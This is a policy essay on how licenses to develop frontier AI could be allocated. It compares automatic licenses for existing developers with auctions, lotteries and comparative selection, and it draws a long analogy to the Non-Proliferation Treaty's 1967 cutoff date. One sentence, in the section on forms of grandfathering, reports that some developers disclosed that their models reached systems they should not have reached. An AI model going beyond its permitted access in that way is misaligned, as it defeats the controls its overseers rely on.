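# Automatic Licenses for Existing Frontier AI Developers or Open Competition

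## Frontier AI licenses and the ways of choosing who holds them

A frontier AI license is a revocable official permission to develop or release frontier AI, under a law that forbids doing so without one. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. No US statute creates such a license. Two senators proposed one in 2023, and another senator introduced his own version on December 3, 2026. Over one summer between those proposals, the federal government decided case by case when certain models could be released to the public.

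Any government that adopts licensing has to decide who gets the licenses, and some companies are already developing frontier AI. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It also names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An incumbent is a company or state that is already developing frontier AI when a government makes the licensing rule. An entrant is any other company or state that wants a license. The regulator can give incumbents licenses automatically, because of what they have already done, or make them compete with entrants on the same terms. Governments have faced this choice before, over nuclear weapons, airport runways and broadcast frequencies, and in each case those who were already active gained an advantage.

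### What a license permits and who could issue it

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) points out that a license could govern any of the three stages of developing and releasing a frontier model. The developer first assembles a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, which it owns or rents from a cloud company. It then trains the model on that cluster. Finally, it deploys the model, either by letting customers use it through a website or by publishing it for anyone to download. Smith illustrates the full scheme with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in them and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could instead require only a deployment license and attach conditions on how the developer trained the model. Smith thinks licensing deployment alone may leave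 a gap, since a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone has applied to release it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, place licensing checkpoints at training, at the release of a model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model) and at access through the developer's own servers. They model these checkpoints on three US regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from preclinical research through monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another license to operate it.

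In return for the permission, the holder accepts conditions. Smith lists security against theft of the model, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring once the public has access. The license is revocable, so a holder that breaks the conditions can lose it.

Automatic licenses are worth much more to incumbents if they attach to companies rather than to individual models. A licensed company can build later models under the same license. If each model needs its own approval, automatic approval covers only the models already on the market, and its value fades as the frontier moves. The Center for American Progress calls the term "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark", and a model that met it in spring may not meet it in winter.

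The obvious candidate to issue licenses is a national government. Smith considers the US Department of Commerce, which already has staff who test models and control chip exports; the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new agency. Congress would probably have to make the choice. Mark and Scher reason that US courts now read agencies' powers narrowly, and that under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight. A licensing scheme that an agency built on older statutes would be open to challenge.

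An international body acting under a treaty could also issue licenses, though no such body has this power today. It would most likely license states, which would then license companies on their own territory. Its position would be weaker than a national regulator's, because a state can decline to sign a treaty and carry on, while a company under national licensing must comply, stop or move abroad. An actor's outside option is what it would get by refusing to join the licensing regime, and the states that lead in AI have a good one. This gives treaty drafters a reason to offer those states automatic status, a reason that national legislatures have only weakly or not at all.

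### Why a cap changes the question

If a regulator licenses every applicant that meets its standard, licensing one company does not prevent another from getting a license. If the regulator is too lenient with an incumbent, the public bears the risk of an unsafe developer, but no entrant is denied a license as a result.

When the number of licenses is capped, each license granted to one applicant is refused to another, so an automatic license for an incumbent shuts out whoever would otherwise have received it. The regulator must therefore ask whether the incumbent is better than the best applicant it displaced, which is a harder test than whether the incumbent is good enough. The cap also creates rent, which is profit that exists only because a license keeps others out, and the way of choosing license holders determines who receives it.

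A government might cap the number of licenses for several reasons. Each extra developer adds a place where a model can leak or a training run can go wrong. Inspectors are scarce. States that negotiate a limit on AI may find it easier to verify a short list of sites.

The number of licenses can be capped even if no rule sets a limit. If a regulator can examine only four developers a year, or only four can afford the tests, then at most four can be licensed that year, even if the statute allows more. When the regulator's capacity is the limit, the order in which it handles applications determines who gets a license, and a policy of starting with the developers it already knows in effect gives them automatic licenses.

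### The United States in December 2026

Calls for licensing became prominent in 2023. OpenAI openly supported licenses for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. The licensing clause sets no number of licenses. Smith explains that licensing is appealing because liability and similar rules apply after the damage, and some damage may be too severe to wait for.

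The second Trump administration pursued AI deregulation until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive blocked access for non-US citizens, according to CSIS, and the Center for American Progress reports that it in effect took both models away from the public.

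On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system whose standards the White House sets but does not publish.

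The charge is mostly fair, though the summer's practice differed from a license in that no published rule forbade release without permission. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but after June 12 it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company. The episode raises more serious concerns about how license holders are chosen than about the principle of control. The think tank warns that a president could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. The administration finalized its framework in August but did not make it public, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats established developers differently from newcomers.

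On September 29 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It leaves room for later "laws or regulations", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as keeping a tougher federal regime possible.

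*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a license in the strict sense. Senator Adam Schiff's December 3 news release, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

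The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft. Its sponsors outlined it in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could also order a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. These limits would not cap the number of developers. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months.

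The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with duties that rise with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licenses evaluators but not developers. To build or run a frontier model, a large developer must register by keeping a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and no official judges it. The government's main power is to issue emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill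 ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model without requiring its developer to ask permission first. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft, leaked in October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The most restrictive proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, would permanently ban superintelligence,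 in effect capping the number of licenses at zero (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

None of these proposals is known to cap the number of developers, but they could lead to a cap. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the time limit for outside assessments starts running only when the government has licensed an evaluator "with capacity to accept an engagement". The bill also orders a yearly report on whether licensed evaluators can meet demand, so its drafters evidently expect that evaluators may be scarce. If a law like the MONITOR Act required approval before release, and approval depended on the same scarce evaluators, the number of evaluators would limit the number of developers. This is an inference about how the laws would interact, and no sponsor has described such a limit as a goal.

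### Whether anyone has proposed automatic licenses

No bill or proposal described so far gives existing developers a license automatically because they were there first. The reporting, registration and assessment duties in the July text of the FRONTIER Act apply to old and new developers alike. Hashim and colleagues report no automatic licenses in the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing clause contains none. Smith does not suggest them, and Mark and Scher lean against them, since they warn lawmakers about licenses that never expire.

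This negative finding is tentative, because the MONITOR Act is days old, the SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and a treaty text with a fixed list of licensed states may have gone unnoticed. Still, people have argued at length about whether to license frontier AI and very little about who should hold a limited number of licenses, so most of what one can say about automatic licenses for AI has to be inferred from other fields.

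The bills come closest to favoring incumbents in their deadlines. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish its safety framework within one year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. A company that already qualifies on the day of enactment gets the full year, one that qualifies on day 200 gets 165 days, and one that qualifies after day 275 gets 90. An incumbent therefore has up to four times as long to prepare, which is sensible because only a later company could have known the rule in advance.

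### Grandfathering and its four forms

Grandfathering means giving incumbents a right, or exempting them from a rule, because of what they did before a set date. The term comes from laws that Southern US states passed between 1890 and 1908. Some of these laws exempted men from new literacy tests and poll taxes if their ancestors could vote before the Civil War. The tests and taxes kept most Black citizens from voting, while the exemptions spared poor white men. The Supreme Court struck down such exemptions in 1915.

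"Grandfathering" can refer to four quite different advantages for incumbents. A government may exempt them from a rule that binds everyone else, as when an old power plant does not have to meet a new pollution limit until its owner expands it. It may give them a scarce right without requiring an application that could be rejected. It may let everyone apply at the start but favor the holder over challengers when the license comes up for renewal, a legal advantage called a renewal expectancy. Or it may give incumbents more time to comply, as the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would and as the EU AI Act does for models that were on the market before its rules applied.

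These favors have different drawbacks, and a law can grant one without the others. Extra time to adjust is temporary. An exemption from a safety test increases the danger to the public even where licenses are unlimited, and three signatories of the September accord have disclosed that their models got into systems they should not have reached. Automatically awarding a scarce right harms the excluded entrant but need not weaken the safety rules, since the government can hold the incumbent to the same standard as everyone else after the award. Renewal priority looks harmless in the first year but may be the strongest favor, because it can repeat forever. A critic who objects to "grandfathering" AI companies and a defender who replies that companies need time to adjust may be talking about different favors rather than disagreeing.

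### The settings of an automatic license

A legislature that wanted to grant automatic licenses would have to make five design choices, and changing any one of them can matter as much as the decision to grant the licenses.

The cutoff date is the date by which an actor must have done the qualifying act to count as an incumbent. If lawmakers announce a future date, they encourage AI companies to rush large training runs to beat the deadline, which is the opposite of what licensing is for. A past date prevents the rush but rewards whoever happened to be active then. A law can also have no fixed date. The July text of the FRONTIER Act measures a developer's size over the preceding 36 months and repeats the measurement on the first day of every month, so companies move in and out of the category. That suits a law that imposes burdens on large developers. If a law granted privileges this way,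 it would have no closed list of incumbents, and the privilege would soon stop being scarce.

The qualifying act is what a developer must have done before the cutoff date. It could be training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is how the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model. It could be spending at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, which, together with revenue above $50 million, makes a developer "large" under the same bill. It could also be a public release or a record of cooperation with the government. Two existing lists could serve as that record. Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed by June to let CAISI test their models before release. No official has proposed either list as a qualifying act, but a lawmaker could easily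 use one to define "existing developer." Meta and Nvidia would qualify only under the accord, and Microsoft only under the testing agreements.

US constitutional law bears on how long an automatic right to a license should last. Mark and Scher discuss the case of David Roth, who taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university let the contract lapse without giving a reason, and the Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job beyond its term, so the university owed him no hearing. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI license without an end date would create an entitlement without one, whereas a license that lapses unless the holder renews it in time would not. They also warn that, although courts will probably not find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, money already spent on development could create an expectation of one,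 so the statute should state at what stage an entitlement begins. Incumbents have spent the most, and a clause that recognized their past investment as a ground for a license would help give them a legal claim to it. The government would then have to provide notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker to take the license back. A sunset, meaning a date on which an automatic right ends unless the holder wins it again, avoids most of this.

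Conditions are what the incumbent must do to receive and keep the license. Under the lightest conditions, the qualifying act is enough. Under stricter ones, the incumbent must also pass the same safety test as everyone else, or use the license rather than hold it merely to keep a rival out.

If a license is transferable, its holder can sell it or pass it on in a merger. An incumbent that no longer wants to build frontier AI can then still profit from its license, and an entrant must buy from a competitor what the government gave that competitor for free. The FRONTIER Act addresses how a change of ownership affects duties. A developer must file a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners, and an emergency order binds the developer's successors. A licensing law would need an equivalent clause for the privileges a license grants.

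### The alternatives to automatic licenses

Open competition means awarding licenses by a procedure that gives incumbents no formal advantage. They may well still win most of the licenses on merit or money, but they are not guaranteed any.

In an auction, the licenses go to the highest bidders, and the government collects some of the rent that would otherwise stay with the holders. Bids follow expected profit, so they are a good guide to who will use a license commercially but a poor guide to who will use it safely, since a company that plans to spend less on safety can afford to bid more.

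Comparative selection awards licenses to the applicants that a regulator judges best against published criteria. Its great strength is that it selects directly for the quality the government cares about, but it depends on the regulator's ability to measure that quality. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was at a very early stage. Comparative selection also attracts lawsuits. Mark and Scher describe a doctrine under which even a single company may sue if the government, without a rational basis, treated it differently from others in a similar position. They trace the doctrine to a dispute in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one resident before it would connect her water, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. They expect such claims by AI developers to fail if the regulator applies clear standards and documents its reasons.

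A lottery picks the winners at random, usually from applicants who meet a minimum standard. It costs little to run and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores any differences among applicants above that minimum. First come, first served gives the licenses to whoever files a complete application soonest. Anyone can apply, but incumbents already have the lawyers and safety documents, and many would be among the first to file, so the result may be close to an automatic award.

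The last alternative removes the cap and gives a license to everyone who passes a test. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework takes this approach, as does the MONITOR Act, judging from its published descriptions. The regulator no longer chooses the holders, but it still sets the pass mark, and a test with expensive paperwork can exclude entrants as surely as a quota. Smith similarly warns that overly complex rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies.

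A government can also mix these methods. It might give most licenses to incumbents and set aside some licenses or capacity for entrants, called an entrant reserve, which it then allocates by auction or comparative selection.

### Five licenses and eight applicants

In a hypothetical example, a government will issue five licenses, and four incumbents (A to D) and four entrants (E to H) apply for them. A regulator has given each applicant a safety score out of ten, and each applicant has stated how much it would pay for a license, in billions of dollars.

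| Applicant | Status | Safety score | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | incumbent | 9 | 9 |
| B | incumbent | 7 | 6 |
| C | incumbent | 5 | 8 |
| D | incumbent | 3 | 10 |
| E | entrant | 8 | 7 |
| F | entrant | 6 | 4 |
| G | entrant | 4 | 2 |
| H | entrant | 2 | 1 |

The government could give each of the four incumbents an automatic license and let entrants compete for the fifth. It could auction all five licenses or give them to the five safest applicants. Or it could give automatic licenses only to incumbents that score at least 5 and give any remaining licenses to the highest-scoring entrants.

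| Rule | License holders | Sum of safety scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic licenses for A to D, one contested place | A, B, C, D, E | 32 | 3 |
| Auction of all five | A, B, C, D, E | 32 | 3 |
| Comparative selection by safety | A, B, C, E, F | 35 | 5 |
| Automatic licenses for incumbents scoring 5 or more, the rest to the best entrants | A, B, C, E, F | 35 | 5 |

The four rules in the table produce only two outcomes, which differ in whether the weak incumbent D or F gets a license. F is twice as safe as D by the regulator's measure. The other three incumbents get licenses under every rule.

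The automatic rule and the auction give the licenses to the same companies, but for unrelated reasons. D gets one under the automatic rule because it was early, and under the auction because its bid is among the five highest. But the revenue differs. If every winner pays its own bid, auctioning all five licenses raises $40 billion. If only the fifth is auctioned, E pays $7 billion, and the four incumbents keep the other $33 billion as a gift from the public.

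With the same numbers, a lottery among all eight gives D a five-in-eight chance of a license. The winners' average score over many draws would be 5.5, compared with 6.4 under the automatic rule and 7 under comparative selection. Licensing everyone who scores at least 5 selects A, B, C, E and F again, without a cap. If the pass mark is 4, G qualifies too. If the government then wants to issue only five licenses, it must use one of the other methods to decide which qualified applicant to reject.

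The example favors automatic licenses, because A and B are among the three safest applicants and D is the only poor performer among the incumbents. If the cutoff date were late enough for E and F to count as incumbents, six developers would have automatic claims to five licenses, and the rule would break down unless the government raised the cap. Conditional automatic licenses also do not always go to the developers that comparative selection would choose. If G scored 5.5 instead of 4, the five safest applicants would be A, E, B, F and G. Automatic licenses with a floor of 5 would still go to A, B and C, leaving two for E and F, so G would lose to C despite outscoring it.

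## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) uses a cutoff date to separate incumbents from everyone else. It opened for signature on July 1, 1968, took effect in March 1970 and now has about 190 members. Five of them may keep nuclear weapons because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and the others promise never to acquire any. This right is not strictly a license, since nobody issues it or can revoke it.

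### The qualifying act

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before January 1, 1967. A state that had built a bomb but not tested one by then did not qualify, and neither did a state that only had an ally's bombs on its territory.

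Five states met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In theory, a state that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could have revealed it later and claimed the status (Shaker 2016), but no state has tried.

The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to apply for their status, or even sign the treaty to qualify. France and China at first refused to join and did so only in the 1990s, as Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet negotiator, records in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. They still entered as nuclear-weapon states because France had tested a weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. The treaty set no deadline for claiming the status, so they received its full privileges despite waiting more than twenty years.

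A state that tested after the cutoff date counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. According to Shaker, if such a state wanted to join, Article II would immediately forbid it to make nuclear weapons, so it would have to stop production or persuade the members to change the definition. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state, so any of the five could block the change.

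### Why the date lay in the past

The first drafts of the treaty set no cutoff date. The American draft of August 1965 defined a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a date left blank. A March 1966 revision changed the test to "controlling" such weapons but kept the blank. The Soviet draft of September 1965 referred only to parties "possessing" nuclear weapons and included no definitions.

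According to Shaker, Britain's delegate objected to the Soviet wording in July 1966 on two grounds. Without a base date, a state could delay ratifying until it had built its own weapons and then join as a nuclear power. And a state that merely had custody of another state's weapons would "possess" them under that wording. The second point mattered because the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, and the Soviet Union was determined that West Germany should never have its own.

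The two superpowers dealt with both objections in the identical drafts they submitted on August 24, 1967. The explosion requirement excluded states that only had custody of nuclear weapons, and the cutoff date excluded states that met the requirement later. Timerbaev similarly attributes the clause to the concern that a state that built weapons after the treaty took effect might otherwise move into the nuclear category.

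This explains why the treaty has a cutoff date, but not why the date is January 1, 1967. Shaker's account of the definition gives no reason for choosing that day. The drafters may have taken the start of the year in which they were writing. Any cutoff between China's first test on October 16, 1964, and India's on May 18, 1974, would have produced the same list of five states, because no other state is known to have conducted its first test in between.

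It mattered far more that the date had already passed. The deadline was nearly eight months old when the superpowers tabled the clause and exactly eighteen months old when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could read the text and hurry to qualify. If the drafters had instead used the day the treaty took effect, a government with a weapons program would have had more than two years to test a weapon and gain permanent legal status. India was an obvious candidate. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) reports that Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic program, told Prime Minister Nehru in 1960 that he could build a bomb in about a year. Bhabha was probably too optimistic, but an announced deadline would have given his successors a strong argument for more money and faster work.

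Setting the cutoff date in the past kept states from racing to qualify as nuclear-weapon states, but a state could still stay outside the treaty and build nuclear weapons, as several did.

The choice of qualifying act could also have changed the list. Carl Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967. Under the American wording of 1966, with a cutoff date in 1968, Israel could have claimed to control nuclear weapons without ever testing one. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in April 1967 that the best criterion was a state's decision to make or acquire a bomb. But other governments cannot reliably detect such a decision, though they can detect an explosion.

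### The exchange with everyone else

In return for their status, the five promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire any. Under Article III, they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert material from reactors to bombs. The treaty does not require the five to accept these inspections.

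The other members get three things besides their neighbors' restraint. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V offers them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research costs. Engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions for large excavations. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

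The disarmament promise was added to the treaty's articles late, and in a weaker form than Mexico had proposed. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history from the U.S. Department of State, reports that the August 1967 draft made it a declaration of intention in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article that would have bound each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on specific measures, starting with a test ban. The final Article VI requires negotiations in good faith but omits that phrase and the specific measures, and it binds "each of the Parties" rather than the five nuclear-weapon states in particular.

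Weiss doubts that any treaty would have emerged without the promises on disarmament and peaceful technology. But the two sides' obligations are not equally enforceable. Inspectors can catch a non-nuclear state that cheats, but nobody can say when a nuclear-weapon state has failed to negotiate in good faith. Shaker notes that the treaty neither freezes weapons production by the five nuclear-weapon states nor requires them to destroy any weapons. Robichaud writes that by the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other. A legislature that attaches conditions to automatic licenses could avoid this enforcement problem by giving each condition a deadline and a penalty.

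### The hard cases

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and described it as peaceful. That description made no difference to India's status under the treaty, because Article IX(3) covers any "nuclear explosive device", and the test came seven years after the cutoff anyway. India had not signed the treaty, so the test did not violate it. But India faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade as a result, which Weiss says significantly slowed its nuclear power program. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's test, exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

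India is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but Weiss thinks its nuclear agreement with the United States, which led to the exemption, "arguably exploded at least a part of the philosophical foundation" of the treaty. The legal class stayed closed, yet India gained one of the main benefits of membership. This weakens the deterrent effect of a cutoff date, because a government that expects an eventual exemption has a reason to build weapons first and wait.

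Israel has never signed the treaty, acknowledged its weapons or openly tested one, so nobody has had to rule on its status. The states that signed resent the arrangement. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported complaints during the George W. Bush administration that pressure fell more heavily on the treaty's members than on India, Israel and Pakistan.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it was unclear who would inherit its automatic right to nuclear-weapon status. Soviet weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan also had the main Soviet test site. Only Russia took over the status. Robichaud says the other three traded their weapons for economic and security assistance, and they joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. This kept the number of nuclear-weapon states at five, but Article IX(3) has no rule of succession, and reaching this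 outcome took diplomacy and payment.

South Africa built six warheads and never detonated one. It is the only state that has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Robichaud dates the dismantling to 1989. South Africa then joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and let IAEA inspectors in, the route Shaker described for a latecomer. The closed list therefore did not prevent a latecomer from joining the treaty, as long as it was willing to do so without its weapons.

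North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and then left on January 10, 2003, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history organization. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea argued that its 1993 notice had already used up the three months. It has since tested several nuclear devices, but under Article IX(3) these tests cannot make it a nuclear-weapon state. The weakness in this case was the exit clause combined with Article IV, which lets a country develop much of the technology needed for a bomb while it is still a member.

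### From the 1995 extension to the 2026 Review Conference

The treaty originally had something close to a sunset clause. Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. On May 11, 1995, they extended it indefinitely. Timerbaev says they did so only after the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed that they would seek to eliminate their arsenals.

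The non-nuclear states gave up their strongest source of leverage that day, but using it had always been risky, because letting the treaty expire would also have freed their neighbors to build bombs. A sunset clause that ended only the special status of the five nuclear-weapon states, and kept everyone else's commitments in place, would have given them leverage without that danger, but the five would have been very unlikely to agree to one in 1968.

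Only the review conference, held every five years, remains, and the last three have ended without an agreed outcome. In 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York on an eight-page draft. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on May 22 that there was no consensus. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime." The main obstacle was a sentence, which the American delegation insisted on, saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection.

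Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern in this, because the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, though they cannot ignore them. His point is fair but incomplete, because the earlier conferences that ended without a final document, in 1980, 1990 and 1995, broke down over whether the five nuclear-weapon states were honoring Article VI, according to Timerbaev. That dispute continues, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which are all the parts of the original exchange. Iran's complaint in 2026 was also partly about the treaty's two classes of state, since one of its attackers was a nuclear-weapon state and Iran has promised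 not to have nuclear weapons.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Robichaud traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study named eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973, with many more expected to follow as costs fell. After India's test the CIA listed ten more candidates. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, six fewer than the low end of Kennedy's range.

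The eight states on McNamara's list make a rough test of what held the number down.

| State | Built nuclear weapons | US treaty ally | Joined the NPT by the end of 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | yes | no | no |
| India | yes | no | no |
| Israel | yes | no | no |
| South Africa | yes | no | no |
| Sweden | no | no | yes |
| Australia | no | yes | yes |
| Japan | no | yes | yes |
| West Germany | no | yes | yes |

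Every state that joined the treaty early stayed without nuclear weapons, and every state that did not join had built them at some point. This does not prove that the treaty worked, because states that had already decided against the bomb had little reason not to sign. Three of the four states that abstained from building weapons also had an American promise of protection, so the alliance explains their restraint about as well as the treaty does. Only Sweden gave up the option without an alliance, and one case is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

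Some of these allies signed reluctantly. According to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australian atomic energy officials were confident they could build a weapon "on short notice", and their prime minister opposed a twenty-five-year commitment to give up the option. West Germany hesitated for months after the negotiations ended. Allied pressure seems to have brought such states into the treaty, and inspections then made it harder for them to hide a change of mind.

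Robichaud credits several causes. The superpowers gave their allies security guarantees on condition that they not acquire nuclear weapons. Exporters agreed on lists of equipment that they would sell only under inspection. Sanctions, and occasionally air strikes, made cheating riskier. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and cites archival research by the historian Jonathan Hunt on the separate bargains inside alliances. But he thinks a fourth cause, the worldwide norm against acquiring the weapons, may matter more than the others, and the treaty did much to create that norm.

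These causes also reinforced one another. Several important states had not yet ratified the treaty when India tested a nuclear device. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study named after the test's code name, finds that the test hardened American and Canadian policy, and that Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified within two years. The United States and Canada, which both exported nuclear technology, pushed their customers to join the treaty, and the treaty gave them a standard for refusing sales. Supplier controls would probably have been weaker without the treaty, which would have had fewer members without pressure from suppliers.

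The cutoff date deserves less credit than any of these. It kept the number of legally recognized nuclear-weapon states small and settled an argument that could have delayed the negotiations, but it did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### India's charge of discrimination

Weiss thinks India's refusal probably became final once it was clear that the definition would include China and exclude India. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to an emperor who banned drinking but was a drunkard himself. India's delegate also called the offer of peaceful nuclear explosions as a commercial service "atomic apartheid". In June 1968 the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA's list of abstainers includes India,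 Brazil, Argentina and France, which was one of the five states that benefited from the definition.

*NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defense institute IDSA, draws on Indian government papers from April 1968 and concludes that India used idealist language to cover its national interest, which included keeping the option of a bomb. M. A. Husain, an Indian diplomat, privately doubted that India could defend its main complaint, that the treaty did nothing about the growth of existing arsenals, but advised his government to keep making it to justify not signing. A committee suggested voting for stronger disarmament clauses and then calling them insufficient.

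This weakens India's credibility as a critic, but the treaty clearly does discriminate, and its defenders have to show that the discrimination is worth it. Their best reply is that eliminating all nuclear weapons was not possible in 1968, because the superpowers would not disarm, and that a world with twenty or thirty nuclear states would have been more dangerous for everyone, including the states left out. A non-nuclear state gives up the bomb and in return gets some assurance that its neighbors have given it up too. This reply depends on eventual disarmament. Japan's delegate said the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states would disappear only once all states had eliminated their nuclear weapons. Without progress on disarmament under Article VI, an inequality that was meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

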